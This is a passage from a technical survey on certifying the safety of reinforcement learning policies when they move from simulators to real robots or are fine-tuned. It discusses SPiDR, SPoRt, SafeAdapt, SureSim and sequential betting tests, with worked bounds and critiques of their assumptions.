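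The test does not check the bound. The paper gives no values for $L_c$, $\alpha_c$, $\beta_c$, $e_0$ or $D_c$, so readers cannot compare the guaranteed probability with the observed one. Rabiei and colleagues acknowledge that the variation in the command is hard to measure separately, because the policy's commands depend on how the drone moves.

The simulated drone does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions either. Its equations of motion contain no noise, so a given state, thrust and tilt lead to exactly one next state. Two different tilts lead to different next states, and the total variation distance between the next-state distributions is 1 however small the difference in tilt, so no finite $L_c$ exists. The paper argues that the assumption holds for systems with Gaussian noise and smooth average dynamics, and counts the quadrotor among them, but it simulates the quadrotor without noise.

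Adding noise would make $L_c$ finite but not necessarily small. Suppose that in each time step of 0.05 seconds, gusts change the drone's horizontal velocity by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 meters per second. Near hover, one degree of tilt changes the velocity by about 0.0086 meters per second in one step, so $L_c$ is about 0.034 per degree. Then the 0.10 in the first illustration becomes 1.7, and the theorem guarantees nothing. Weaker gusts make $L_c$ even larger, although they presumably make the drone easier to fly.

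The training constraint also does not match the theorem, which requires the expected number of unsafe steps in a run to be at most 0.025. The training program instead limited the discounted cost averaged over the steps of a run to 0.025. A policy that spends two steps of every 100-step run in the unsafe region meets the second limit, but none of its runs is safe. Rabiei and colleagues argue that the two costs are close because the discount factor is close to 1, but this does not account for the division by the number of steps.

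### SPiDR

The Wasserstein distance avoids the difficulty with noise, because it assigns a distance of one millimeter to two next states that lie a millimeter apart. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to train policies for real robots. The policy must keep its expected total discounted cost within a budget, where the cost might be 1 for every step in which a joint gets too close to its limit.

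As and colleagues start from domain randomization, a common training method that uses many copies of a simulator with different physical parameters, such as mass or motor strength. The engineer can require the average cost over all copies to stay within the budget, but they give a small example in which this fails. In every simulator, one action leads with probability 0.51 to a state that brings both reward and cost, and a second action leads there with probability 0.50. On the machine, the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.51. If the budget corresponds to exactly 0.51, training selects the first action because it earns more reward, and the machine exceeds the budget. This can happen however small the differences between simulator and machine are, because the probabilities are too low in every simulator and the policy uses the whole budget.

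To leave room for such errors, the engineer needs to know how much they can add to the cost. For a given simulator, let $W(s,a)$ be the Wasserstein distance between its next-state distribution and the machine's, after action $a$ in state $s$. Let $L_V$ be the most that the expected future cost on the machine changes per unit of distance between states. Then

$$C_{\text{machine}}\;\le\;\mathbb E\big[C_{\text{simulator}}\big]+\frac{\gamma L_V}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\big[W(s,a)\big]$$

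where the averages run over the simulators and, for $W$, also over the states and actions that the policy meets in them. If the simulators misplace the robot by 1 millimeter per step, $L_V$ is 2 per meter and $\gamma=0.99$, the machine's cost can exceed the simulated average by about 0.2.

SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", charges the policy for this error during training. In principle, the penalty for each step is the factor $\gamma L_V/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest $W$ of any simulator. A policy that keeps within the budget despite the penalties also keeps within it on the machine. But nobody can compute $W$ without data from the machine, so SPiDR replaces it with the disagreement among simulators:

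1. The policy chooses an action in one simulator.
2. Several other simulators, with randomly drawn parameters, each predict the next state from the same state and action.
3. The program computes the variance of these predictions for each component of the state and adds the variances up to a total $v$.
4. It raises the cost of the step from $c$ to $c+\lambda v$, where $\lambda$ is a fixed penalty weight, and passes the result to an ordinary training method for problems with cost limits.

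The policy thus learns to avoid situations in which the simulators disagree, such as those in which a four-legged robot is about to stumble.

Disagreement only measures how the simulators differ from one another, so the proof needs assumptions that tie the machine to them. The next-state distributions of the machine and of each simulator must lie within a stated KL divergence of the simulators' average. The states must stay in a bounded region, the future cost must change smoothly with the state, and the simulators' predictions must always have some minimum spread. Under these conditions, a large enough $\lambda$ makes the penalty at least as large as the true error with high probability. But the constants in the proof grow with the number of possible states, so the proof does not directly apply to a robot whose position varies continuously.

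The required size of $\lambda$ depends on how much the simulators' dynamics differ from the machine's. If every simulator in the family leaves out tire slip, they may all agree closely and still be wrong about the machine. Adding more simulators from that family makes the estimate of their agreement more precise but gives no information about tire slip.

### SPiDR on real robots

As and colleagues tested policies trained only in simulation, running five trials on a remote-controlled race car and ten on the four-legged Unitree Go1. On the Go1, a time step had a cost of 1 if any joint entered the outer quarter of its range, where the legs can hit each other. SPiDR kept the measured cost within the budget on both robots. Ordinary domain randomization met the budget in simulation but far exceeded it on both robots. The Go1 results were similar with a different training algorithm.

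SPiDR's caution did little to reduce its performance. On the car, its slower policies even did better at the task, because the policies from domain randomization often overshot the target. On the Go1, SPiDR completed every trial without falling, whereas RAMU, an earlier robust method, followed the commands in about 12% of trials and fell in the rest. As and colleagues point out that RAMU trained on a single simulator setting, which may explain much of the difference.

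In one simulated test of SPiDR, the training simulators all used a simplified car model, and the test model added tire forces and detailed motor behavior. SPiDR was the only method that stayed within the safety limit. Penalizing disagreement among the simulators can therefore help even when they all leave out the same physics, although the theory does not guarantee this. More variety alone was not enough, since domain randomization still exceeded the limit after the researchers widened the range of the car's throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9.

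As and colleagues chose the penalty weight $\lambda$ partly from trials on the real robots. They recommend starting with a large $\lambda$ and lowering it on the machine until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first policy is safe if the initial $\lambda$ is large enough, which the engineer has to judge from experience. The later policies rely on real trials, and lowering $\lambda$ this far uses up the safety margin that the theorem requires. On the car, the researchers tried weights of 0, 45, 55, 60 and 65.

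Five or ten trials are also far too few for a certificate. Even if each of the ten runs on the Go1 had stayed within the budget, the true share of runs that exceed it could be as high as 37%, at 99% confidence. The budget applies to the average cost, so a policy can meet it and still have some very bad runs.

Tangri and Calliess object that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure and does not certify the individual policy on the actual machine. They ran SPiDR on three simulated benchmarks with deliberately optimistic training simulators, and it stayed safe in all three, but with a penalty tuned for each environment. Their method instead tests each new policy on recorded runs from the real system.

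An earlier approach, Sim-to-Lab-to-Real (Hsu and colleagues, 2023), puts a more accurate intermediate environment between the simulator and the real world and adds a learned shield. The intermediate environment can expose errors in the simulator, but not errors that both share.

### Training against disturbed actions

Earlier transfer methods train an agent in a controlled environment where accidents do no harm, then move it to the real one. The transfer is safe as long as the dynamics that matter for safety stay the same, which holds if the floor changes color but not if it becomes more slippery. In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) aim for safety when those dynamics change too. In their experiments, the resulting policies were robust to such changes and safe after transfer.

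*Robustifying RL Agents for Safe Transfer through Action Disturbances* (2024) compared several ways of training agents to be robust, including adding random noise to their actions and having an adversary alter them. Agents trained with disturbed actions tended to have lower worst-case costs without losing overall performance. In challenging environments, some of the robust agents transferred without any safety violation, while the non-robust ones did not.

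A short calculation shows why disturbing the actions can prepare a policy for different dynamics. Suppose that with probability 0.1 an adversary replaces the chosen action $a$ with another action $a'$. The next state then has the distribution

$$0.9\,P(\cdot\mid s,a)+0.1\,P(\cdot\mid s,a')$$

A policy that is safe against every such adversary is also safe on any machine whose transitions have this form. That may include a drone in a side wind, if a different steering command would move the drone the same way the wind does. It does not include a more slippery corridor if the agent slips with the same probability whatever it does, because no disturbance of its actions can then reproduce the extra slipping.

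### Interval models

The interval models described earlier can also be used when the dynamics change, because the policy's worst performance over the ranges bounds its performance on every machine whose transition probabilities lie within them. Schnitzer and colleagues took these models from earlier work and combined them with a certificate over tasks.

In the corridor, suppose the simulated slip probability is 0.02 and the engineer allows for up to 0.02 more on the real floor. The calculation starts at the far end. With one step to go, the agent succeeds with probability at least 0.96, with two steps to go at least $0.96^2$, and from the start at least $0.96^5\approx 0.815$. This bound holds even if the real slip probability varies from step to step, as long as it never exceeds 0.04. In a larger model, a program works backwards in the same way, using the least favorable permitted probabilities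 in every state.

To certify a share of tasks, the engineer uses this worst case in place of $J$. With the allowance of 0.02, corridors with $p=0.02$ still pass at $B=0.8$ and those with $p=0.10$ still fail. If 25 of 250 tested corridors fail, the certificate again has $\varepsilon\approx 0.15$, but it now also holds for real floors within the allowance. With an allowance of 0.03, the worst case for corridors with $p=0.02$ drops to 0.774, which is below $B$, so every corridor fails.

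This resembles the earlier test of each task's neighborhood, except that the program calculates the worst case, so it doesn't miss a bad task between two sampled ones. The method can also give a much tighter bound than $T\eta$, which treats every difference between simulator and machine as a possible accident. If a simulator mispredicts a drone's drift in open space, the interval calculation accounts for the lack of nearby obstacles.

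The ranges have to allow for differences between the simulator and the machine, and rollouts in the simulator do not measure those differences. Schnitzer and colleagues calculate their ranges from the number of times each transition occurred, so the ranges reflect sampling error and shrink as the data grow. In their drone example, with up to a million rollouts per task, the policy's true success probability in the worst test task was 0.711 and the calculated bound was 0.710. This is an excellent result for certifying the policy in the simulator, but such narrow ranges leave almost no room for a real drone to behave differently.

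The method also requires a list of the possible transitions and sets the probability of all others to zero. If the real robot can fall off a ledge that the simulator does not contain, the model does not cover the robot, however wide its ranges for the other transitions are.

Schnitzer and colleagues attribute the looser interval bounds on the larger BridgeWorld grid to dividing the permitted error among more transitions, but this division alone has a modest effect. With Hoeffding's inequality, 1,000 observations of each action in each state and a total permitted error of 0.0001, the range for each transition probability extends 0.078 to either side of the estimate for 10 transitions and 0.103 for 86,912. Having fewer observations per state widens the ranges more, and a larger model has fewer because it spreads the same rollouts over more states. With 100 observations instead of 1,000, the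 range for 86,912 transitions extends 0.33 to either side. If an action never occurred in some state, its possible outcomes can have almost any probability.

The calculation also uses the worst value for each transition separately, even when those values cannot occur together. A drone may face a wind from the left or the right, but the model assumes the worse of the two at each place, even if that means a left wind in one place and a right wind in the next. Schnitzer and colleagues reduce the sampling error by pooling transitions known to have the same probability. In the corridor, all five steps share one slip probability, so each run provides up to five observations of it instead of one for each step. Pooling narrows the ranges for the simulator, but the allowance for the machine still has to come from a physical limit or measurements on the machine.

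## When the policy itself is adapted to the target

So far, the policy has stayed as it was when the engineer tested it. But teams often fine-tune a policy for a new setting by training it further on that setting's reward. The certificate then no longer holds, even if the environment hasn't changed, partly because the fine-tuned policy can enter states that the old one never reached in testing.

Suppose there is an open stairwell to the left of the corridor's starting point. The certified policy always moves right, so none of its 250,000 rollouts come near the stairwell, and they would look the same with or without a railing there. If someone retrains the agent to collect a parcel on the left first, its safety depends on whether the stairwell has a railing.

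Most methods for this problem assume that only the reward or the goal changes, while the dynamics, the starting conditions and the definition of safety stay fixed. This assumption holds for a robot that has to work faster in the same building. An engineer whose robot moves to a building with more slippery floors also needs one of the corrections for changed dynamics.

### How a safety margin can cause accidents

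Even an update meant to make a controller safer can make it unsafe. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* gives an example with a single number $x$ that must not fall below zero. The engineer's model predicts that a command $u$ changes $x$ at the rate $u$. The actual rate is $-(1+x)u$, which is in the opposite direction. The original policy always gives the command $-0.3$, which raises $x$, so every run is safe. In 90% of these runs, the model's error never exceeds about 1.34.

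The engineer now builds a new controller that allows for errors of up to 1.34. According to the faulty model, this requires positive commands, which in reality push $x$ below zero in every run. The bound of 1.34 was correct for the old policy, but the error depends on the command, and under the new controller it exceeds 1.34 every time.

### Limiting how much more likely an action can become

One remedy is to let the new policy choose only actions that the old one also chose fairly often. The probability of a run with states $s_0,\dots,s_T$ and actions $a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}$ is

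$$\mu(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states and $P$ the dynamics. If we divide the run's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, $\mu$ and $P$ cancel, and only the ratios of the action probabilities remain. If no action is ever more than $\kappa$ times as likely as before, the whole run is at most $\kappa^T$ times as likely. Adding up all runs that end in an accident gives

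$$\Pr_{\text{new}}[\text{accident}]\;\le\;\kappa^T\,\Pr_{\text{old}}[\text{accident}]$$

This applies the density-ratio rule $w\varepsilon$ to runs instead of tasks. With $\kappa=1.1$ and 20 steps, it multiplies the failure bound by $1.1^{20}\approx 6.7$. The rule allows no change to the policy that always moves right, because any other action has an infinite ratio.

A certificate on the share of tasks also carries over to the adapted policy if $J$ is the probability of finishing without an accident and the limit $\kappa$ holds in every task. If the old policy is certified at threshold $B$, the adapted policy is certified at $1-\kappa^T(1-B)$, with the same $\varepsilon$ and the same confidence. To guarantee a threshold of 0.8 after this much fine-tuning, the engineer has to certify the old policy at about 0.97.

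The factor $\kappa^T$ can make the bound far too pessimistic. Suppose the agent can take careful steps, which never slip, or fast steps, which slip with probability 0.1. The old policy takes a fast step 10% of the time and the new one 11%, so $\kappa=1.1$. Over 20 steps, the probability of at least one slip rises from 18.2% to 19.8%, but the bound exceeds 100%. The bound is this loose because it includes a factor of 1.1 for every action in a run with a slip, even though the careful steps that make up most of the run have become slightly less likely.

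The earlier argument about two runs that stay identical until they separate gives a tighter limit here than the ratio. The policies' action distributions differ by 0.01 in total variation distance, so the accident probability rises by at most $1-0.99^{20}$, or 18.2 percentage points, to 36.4%. The ratio gives a tighter limit when accidents are rare. If the old policy has an accident in 0.1% of runs, the new policy's accident probability is at most 0.7% by the ratio and 18.3% by total variation.

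### SPoRt

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, proved a general form of the ratio rule. Suppose a first system, with starting distribution $\mu_1$, dynamics $P_1$ and policy $\pi_1$, breaks a safety rule in a run of $T$ steps with probability at most $\varepsilon_1$. Suppose also that a second system satisfies, for all states and actions and every step $t$ from 1 to $T$,

$$\mu_2(s)\le\kappa_0\,\mu_1(s),\qquad P_2(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi_2(a\mid s)\le\kappa_t\,P_1(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi_1(a\mid s)$$

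Then the second system breaks the rule with probability at most $\varepsilon_1\prod_{t=0}^{T}\kappa_t$. If the starting distribution and the dynamics are unchanged and every step has the same limit $\kappa$, this becomes

$$\varepsilon_{\text{task}}=\varepsilon_{\text{base}}\,\kappa^T$$

where "base" refers to the old policy and "task" to the new one. The method works as follows:

1. Run the base policy $N$ times from random starting states and count the failed runs. The Clopper–Pearson formula then gives $\varepsilon_{\text{base}}$. This bounds the failure probability of one run, not the share of failing tasks.
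2. Choose the highest acceptable failure probability $\varepsilon_{\max}$ and set $\kappa=(\varepsilon_{\max}/\varepsilon_{\text{base}})^{1/T}$.
3. In every state, replace the new policy's action distribution with the closest one, measured by KL divergence, whose ratio to the base policy never exceeds $\kappa$.
4. Run only this corrected policy, including during training.

Both policies draw their actions from normal distributions. The corrected policy's distribution must be narrower than the base policy's, since otherwise the ratio of its density to the base policy's could grow without limit in the tails. Its mean also can't move far. For a single action and $\kappa=1.1$, it can shift by at most about 9% of the base policy's standard deviation. A base policy that varies its actions more leaves more room for change, but the added variation may also make it less safe.

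The certificate for the base policy covers every policy within the limit at once, so the bound holds for each version that training produces. But it applies to each run separately, so with a limit of 10%, a thousand training runs could include about a hundred failures.

Cloete and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot with 44 sensor readings and two controls, one for driving and one for turning. The robot had to reach a goal within a time limit without entering a hazard on the way. About 10,000 runs gave $\varepsilon_{\text{base}}=0.9\%$, at a confidence of all but one in ten million. To keep $T$ small, the researchers let the policy act only a tenth as often as usual and shortened the longest permitted run from 100 steps to 21. They then trained new policies to reach the goal faster:

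| $\kappa$ | Limit guaranteed in advance | Limit from 1,000 test runs | Average steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 0.9% | about 2.5% | 14.0 |
| 1.12 | 10% | about 2.5% | 13.7 |
| 100 | none | about 2.5% | about 12.0 |

The guarantee becomes worthless at a $\kappa$ of about 1.25. At 1.12, the robot is 2% faster and the certified limit rises elevenfold to 10%. With the original 100 steps, the same limit would have required a $\kappa$ of 1.024. The base policy's 2.5% limit is higher than 0.9% because it comes from fewer runs.

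The result in the last row depends on training the policy with the correction in place. When the researchers trained a policy without accounting for the hazard and corrected it only afterwards, its average path at $\kappa=100$ ran through the hazard.

An engineer who can safely test the new policy should do so, because here a thousand runs give a much better limit than the formula does at $\kappa=1.12$. The formula is useful before the first run, when nobody yet knows whether testing is safe.

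### Three methods from 2026

*Conformal Policy Control*, by Prinster and colleagues, uses recorded data to set how far a new policy may depart from a safe one. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* limits how much each update can increase the error of the controller's model. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) certifies a region of network parameters in which every policy is safe on the source task.

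| | Conformal Policy Control | Iterative barrier functions | SafeAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is guaranteed | The average loss stays close to a chosen tolerance | The next policy stays in the safe region with a chosen probability, at confidence $1-\delta$ | The policy never chooses an action labeled unsafe |
| On which task | The one that produced the data | The one that produced the data | The source task only |
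| Main assumptions | A safe starting policy, known action probabilities, a stable mix of situations | Known limits on how fast the dynamics, the model and the controller can change | Finitely many states, complete hazard labels, no random choice of actions |
| Tested systems | Three tables of data; a network with 14 million parameters | A pendulum, a flat maze with 17 obstacles, a simulated quadcopter | Grids of up to 8×8 squares |

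### Conformal Policy Control

Prinster and colleagues consider an agent that observes a situation and takes one action. Their method caps each of the new policy's action probabilities at $\beta$ times the safe policy's, then rescales them to add up to 1.

For example, the safe policy may choose action A 90% of the time and B 10%, while the new policy chooses A 20% of the time and B 80%. With $\beta=2$, the method cuts B to 20%, and after rescaling, the mixed policy chooses each action half the time. If B breaks a rule in 10% of cases and A never does, the violation rate is 1% under the safe policy, 5% under the mixed policy and 8% under the new one.

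The engineer doesn't know these rates in advance, so the method estimates them by reweighting data from the safe policy. It starts with a very small $\beta$, which reproduces the safe policy, and raises it until the estimated loss, plus an allowance for the next, unseen case, would exceed the tolerance. With plenty of data and a tolerance of 5%, it would stop near $\beta=2$. If B were as safe as A in the data, the method could allow the new policy in full. The SPoRt rule would still multiply the base limit by 8, because it doesn't account for which actions cause violations.

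For a tolerance $\tau$ and a largest possible loss $b$, the theorem bounds the average loss by

$$\tau+\max(\tau,\,b-\tau)\,\sigma$$

where $\sigma$ limits how much, in relative terms, the chosen $\beta$ can change on average when one data point is replaced by another. With $\tau=0.2$, $b=1$ and $\sigma=0.05$, the bound is 0.24. Like other basic conformal guarantees, it has no separate confidence $1-\delta$. The theorem also requires exact weights, which take too long to compute, and the experiments use approximations.

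In one experiment, a language model proposed sequences of 32 tokens, as a stand-in for designing molecules. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the feasibility rules. Control that tolerated more than 60% infeasible proposals gave slightly better final sequences than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. But an infeasible sequence here only wastes an evaluation, and a user who has to prevent accidents could not accept such tolerances.

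The method avoids the factor $\kappa^T$ by treating the whole sequence as one action, but the token probabilities still multiply. If each of 32 tokens becomes 1.1 times as likely, the sequence becomes 21 times as likely, and a few data points may have most of the total weight.

### Iterative control with barrier functions

A control barrier function gives each state a number that is zero or higher in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The number could be based on the distance to the nearest obstacle. At every moment, the controller considers only commands that keep this number from falling too fast, and picks the one closest to the command it would otherwise give. Because its model of the dynamics is imperfect, it adds a margin $r$ for the model's error. The example with $x$ showed what can go wrong when the engineer measures this error under one controller and uses the measurement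 for another.

The iterative method updates the margin in rounds:

1. Run the current controller, with margin $r_j$, from random starting states and record the model's largest error in each run.
2. Take a high quantile $q_j$ of these errors, for example one that covers slightly more than 90% of runs.
3. Work out a constant $c$ such that changing the margin by some amount changes the largest error in any run by at most $c$ times that amount.
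4. Choose the smallest new margin with $r_{j+1}\ge q_j+c\,|r_{j+1}-r_j|$.

With $r_j=2$, $q_j=1.5$ and $c=0.3$, the new margin is 1.615. The extra 0.115 over $q_j$ accounts for the shift that the update causes. With confidence $1-\delta$, the next controller keeps the system in the safe region with at least the chosen probability. This confidence applies to one update, so a guarantee over twenty updates needs a smaller $\delta$ for each.

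The hard part is $c$, which depends on Lipschitz constants of the unknown dynamics and grows exponentially with the length of the run. The paper suggests estimating part of $c$ from data, but samples alone give only a lower bound on such a constant, as Keslin found for noisy simulators.

In the maze, each round used 200 runs to set the margin and 500 to check it. The model's error had to stay within the margin in at least 90% of runs. It did so in 99.8% with the iterative method, 87.2% without the allowance for the shift, and 66.8% when the first measured margin was kept throughout. The experiment supports the bound on the model's error, but none of the three versions had a collision, so it doesn't show that the vehicle needed the bound to stay safe. Each update changed only the margin, so the goal stayed the same.

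### SafeAdapt

SafeAdapt needs no sampled runs for its guarantee. The engineer provides a rule that labels an action unsafe in a given state if it has any chance of leading directly to an accident. The method then takes three steps:

1. List every state that has at least one unsafe action, along with its safe actions.
2. Find a large box around the source policy's network parameters in which every policy gives the safe actions enough total probability in all listed states. A program that tracks the range of each value through the network checks the whole box at once.
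3. Train on the new task, and after every update move any parameter that has left the box back to its edge.

In a state with three safe actions and one unsafe one, "enough" means that the safe actions have a total probability above 75%. At least one safe action then has a probability above 25% and the unsafe one is below 25%, so an agent that always takes the most likely action takes a safe one. This holds with certainty, without $\varepsilon$ or $\delta$, if the labels are right and every listed state has a safe action.

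SPoRt's bound is available before the new policy runs, so Anisimov and colleagues are wrong to count SPoRt among methods that cannot give guarantees in advance and need resource-intensive evaluations of the updated policy. They are right that the bound becomes worthless over long runs.

The experiments on SafeAdapt used Frozen Lake, a grid on which the agent must avoid holes in the ice, and Poisoned Apple, a 5×5 grid with good and poisoned apples. For the new task, the holes or apples were in different places. After adaptation on a 4×4 Frozen Lake, all methods solved the new task every time. On the original task, SafeAdapt was safe in all runs, compared with 10% for ordinary fine-tuning and 60% for a standard method for preventing forgetting. On the 8×8 Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt did slightly worse on the new task.

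**Keeping a policy safe on the source task does not make it safe on the target.** In the Poisoned Apple results, the original policy lies at the center of the certified box and never picks up a poisoned apple on the source task. On the new task it collected all the good apples, worth 1 point each, but its total reward was −0.04, so it must have picked up at least one poisoned apple, which costs a point. Training then steered the policy away from the poison, but the certificate did not require this.

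The source certificate covers the target if every action that is unsafe in the target was also labeled unsafe in the source. The engineer can prepare for the target by labeling every square that might hold a hole there as unsafe. But each extra label can shrink the box, and Anisimov and colleagues do not guarantee that the box contains a policy that can do the new task.

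## Using data from the target

Every method so far needs an assumption about the target that source data cannot confirm. With data from the target, an engineer can avoid the assumption by certifying the policy on the target, replace part of it with a measurement, or discover after deployment that the assumption has failed.

### Certifying afresh

The rules for a source certificate apply unchanged to tasks drawn at random from the target. If a frozen policy passes in 90 such tasks without a failure, at most 5% of target tasks fail, at 99% confidence. The calculation needs no density ratio, distance or Lipschitz constant. Reaching the same limit from source tasks takes more of them, and sometimes no number is enough:

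| What the engineer relies on | Failure rate to certify where the tests take place | Tasks without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on the target | 5% | 90 target tasks |
| Total variation distance of at most 0.03 | 2% | 228 source tasks |
| Density ratio of at most 3 | 1.67% | 275 source tasks |
| Density ratio of at most 10 | 0.5% | 919 source tasks |
| Total variation distance of at most 0.05 | 0% | Impossible |

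At a ratio of 10, one target task therefore replaces about ten source tasks. If the source is a simulator, 919 simulated tasks may still take less work than 90 real ones, especially since finding $J$ in each real task can take hundreds of runs. An engineer who can do only one run per task can certify the next episode instead. In that case, 90 successful runs in 90 different tasks limit the next run's probability of failure to 5%.

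Even 90 runs are more than most robot laboratories carry out. According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a paper on comparing robot policies, robot manipulation evaluations are often limited to 10–60 trials. Even with 60 trials and no failures, the 99% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 7.4%. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) lists cost, time, hardware wear and the risk of the test itself among the reasons real trials are scarce.

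For some policies, that risk rules out testing first and certifying later. Even a policy that fails in only 1% of runs has a 60% chance of failing at least once in 90 runs, and a failure of an insulin-dosing policy would harm a patient. In such cases, the engineer needs a bound from source data to justify the first run on the target, and can use target runs to tighten the bound afterwards.

### Combining simulated and real runs

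Simulated runs can reduce the number of real ones without introducing the simulator's errors into the result. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that corrects many cheap predictions using a few accurate measurements. Their system, SureSim, works as follows:

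1. Draw $n+N$ tasks from the target and build a simulated copy of each.
2. Choose $n$ of them at random and run the policy both on the real robot, with score $Y_i$, and in the simulator, with score $f_i$.
3. Run the policy in the other $N$ tasks in the simulator only.
4. Add the average difference from step 2 to the simulated average from step 3:

$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)+\frac1N\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+N}f_i$$

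Suppose the policy scores 0.80 on average in 60 real corridors and 0.86 in their simulated copies, a difference of 0.06. If it averages 0.88 in 700 more simulated corridors, its estimated average score in real corridors is $0.88-0.06=0.82$. This estimate is unbiased even if the simulator is badly wrong, because subtracting the difference corrects for the simulator's average error.

The confidence interval must cover the uncertainty in both averages. In this two-stage version, the engineer splits the permitted error between them, and Badithela and colleagues recommend giving about 90% of it to the average of the differences. Their main version treats all the data as one sample and needs fewer simulated runs for the same precision.

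More simulation can make the second average as precise as needed, but it doesn't make the first more precise. The method therefore helps only if the differences $Y-f$ vary less than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $c$, the variance of the differences is $2(1-c)\sigma^2$, which is below $\sigma^2$ only when $c$ exceeds 0.5.

In SureSim's experiments, simulation saved more real trials when simulated scores correlated more strongly with real ones. A robot arm picked up toy kitchen items using a policy trained only on a tomato, and the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. With 60 objects tested both in reality and in simulation, plus 700 tested only in simulation, the 90% confidence interval for the average score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real runs alone. SureSim reached the 0.16 width with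 over 25% fewer real trials than real testing alone would have needed. For a second policy, the saving was just over 20% at a correlation of 0.59, and there was none at a correlation of about zero.

The additional simulated objects came from a public collection, not from the same distribution as the real ones. Badithela and colleagues filtered out categories and shapes with no real counterpart, but the theorem requires all tasks to come from one distribution. If the public objects are easier to grasp than the real ones, the estimate is too high, and the paired runs cannot reveal this.

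SureSim certifies an average, and it helps little when a policy almost never fails. Suppose 60 real runs and their simulated copies all succeed. The differences between real and simulated outcomes are then all zero, but at 90% confidence, the real robot could still fail in up to 3.8% of tasks where the simulator predicts success. The 60 real runs alone give the same limit.

### Stopping the tests at any time

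A simulator can also help decide when enough real tests have taken place. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, describe a method that allows the engineer to stop after any number of real runs. It tests a candidate value $q$ for the share of passing tasks by betting imaginary money against it. Let $y_t$ be 1 if the policy passes in the $t$-th task and 0 if it fails. Starting from 1, the wealth after $n$ tasks is

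$$E_n(q)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda_t\,(y_t-q)\big)$$

where the engineer chooses the bet $\lambda_t$ before seeing $y_t$. If $q$ is the true share, each factor averages 1, so nobody can expect to make money. The probability that the wealth ever reaches $1/\delta$ is then at most $\delta$, and the engineer can reject any $q$ for which it does.

To certify a failure rate of at most 5% at 99% confidence, the engineer bets against $q=0.95$ until the wealth reaches 100. With the largest possible bet, this takes 90 straight passes, the same number as before, but a single failure reduces the wealth to zero. With half that bet, it takes 178 straight passes, but a failure only halves the wealth, and 27 more passes restore it.

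Chen and Weng use simulators to set the size of each bet. A poor simulator leads to badly sized bets and more real tests, but the certificate is still valid because the argument holds for any bets placed in advance. Their method improves on that of Mahboob and colleagues, which uses a similar betting scheme to get a more accurate estimate but gives no interval around it.

Earlier work measures the simulator's error directly. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) estimates the gap between simulated and real runs, adds uncertainty of that size to the simulator, and tests the controller in the modified simulator. The zero-failure formula then gives an upper bound on the probability that a run will have a lower safety score than any observed in testing. The controllers tested this way succeeded on small wheeled robots and a four-legged one. But the bound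 applies to runs in the modified simulator, and the paper presents safety on the real robot only as likely. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) found that the gap differs between environments, so a gap measured in the laboratory may be too small for a muddy field.

### Choosing which policy to certify

With several candidate policies and few target tests, an engineer may want to rank the candidates first. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* offers a way to do this for sequences of tasks that change step by step, such as a car whose starting point and goal move one unit further left each time. The paper's certificate function, a neural network, gives each state a number that should:

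- be zero or higher in safe states
- fall steadily as the agent approaches the goal
- fall further from one task to the next
- be negative in unsafe states.

The evaluator then runs each agent in unseen tasks and counts the states that violate these conditions. After a collision, every remaining step counts as a violation.

The tests used four or five training tasks and six or fifteen unseen ones, depending on the environment. Agents with fewer violations solved more of the unseen tasks. Most agents did badly when there was an obstacle to avoid, and some runs had violations in more than 90% of states. The violation count also shows where an agent went wrong, which a success rate does not.

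An engineer can use this ranking to pick a candidate, but then has to certify it on fresh tasks, because the ranking does not bound failures. Under the theorem behind the method, if a function meets all four conditions on the demonstrations, the demonstrated runs reach their goals safely. The theorem does not cover another agent in a new task. The percentage of violations is not a failure probability either. A car that takes a detour may violate the second condition many times and still arrive, while the best-ranked agent may still crash in half the tasks. The unseen tasks also follow one another in a fixed order, so they are not random draws from a target distribution.

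### Measuring the shift

Descriptions of the target's tasks may be easy to collect even when running the policy on them is dangerous. In the earlier tile example, 10% of source corridors are tiled, up to 30% of target corridors may be, and nothing else differs between the two.

Suppose the building manager inspects 30 target corridors and finds three tiled ones. This is exactly the source's share, so any statistical test would find no difference. But at 99% confidence, the true share could be as high as 30%, right at the limit. **A test that finds no difference does not show that two distributions are close**, because the sample may be too small to reveal a difference. With 30 tiled corridors among 300, the upper bound on the true share falls to about 15%. The engineer should use this upper bound rather than the test result.

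As with an estimated density ratio, the chance that the measurement is wrong counts towards $\delta$. To keep 99% confidence overall, the engineer can allow a 0.5% chance of error each for the inspection and the source certificate. The upper limit on the tiled share is then 15.3%, so the ratio is at most 1.53. Certifying a 5% failure rate on the target now requires certifying 3.3% on the source, which takes about 160 source tasks without a failure. The engineer needs 300 inspections and 160 source runs instead of 90 target runs, but no robot has to enter the target building.

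Counting works here because only the tiles change. With many continuous parameters, estimated distances can be useless, as the earlier Wasserstein calculation showed. The problem is worse for total variation distance, because two finite samples of continuous values have no values in common, so the estimated distance between them is 1, the maximum.

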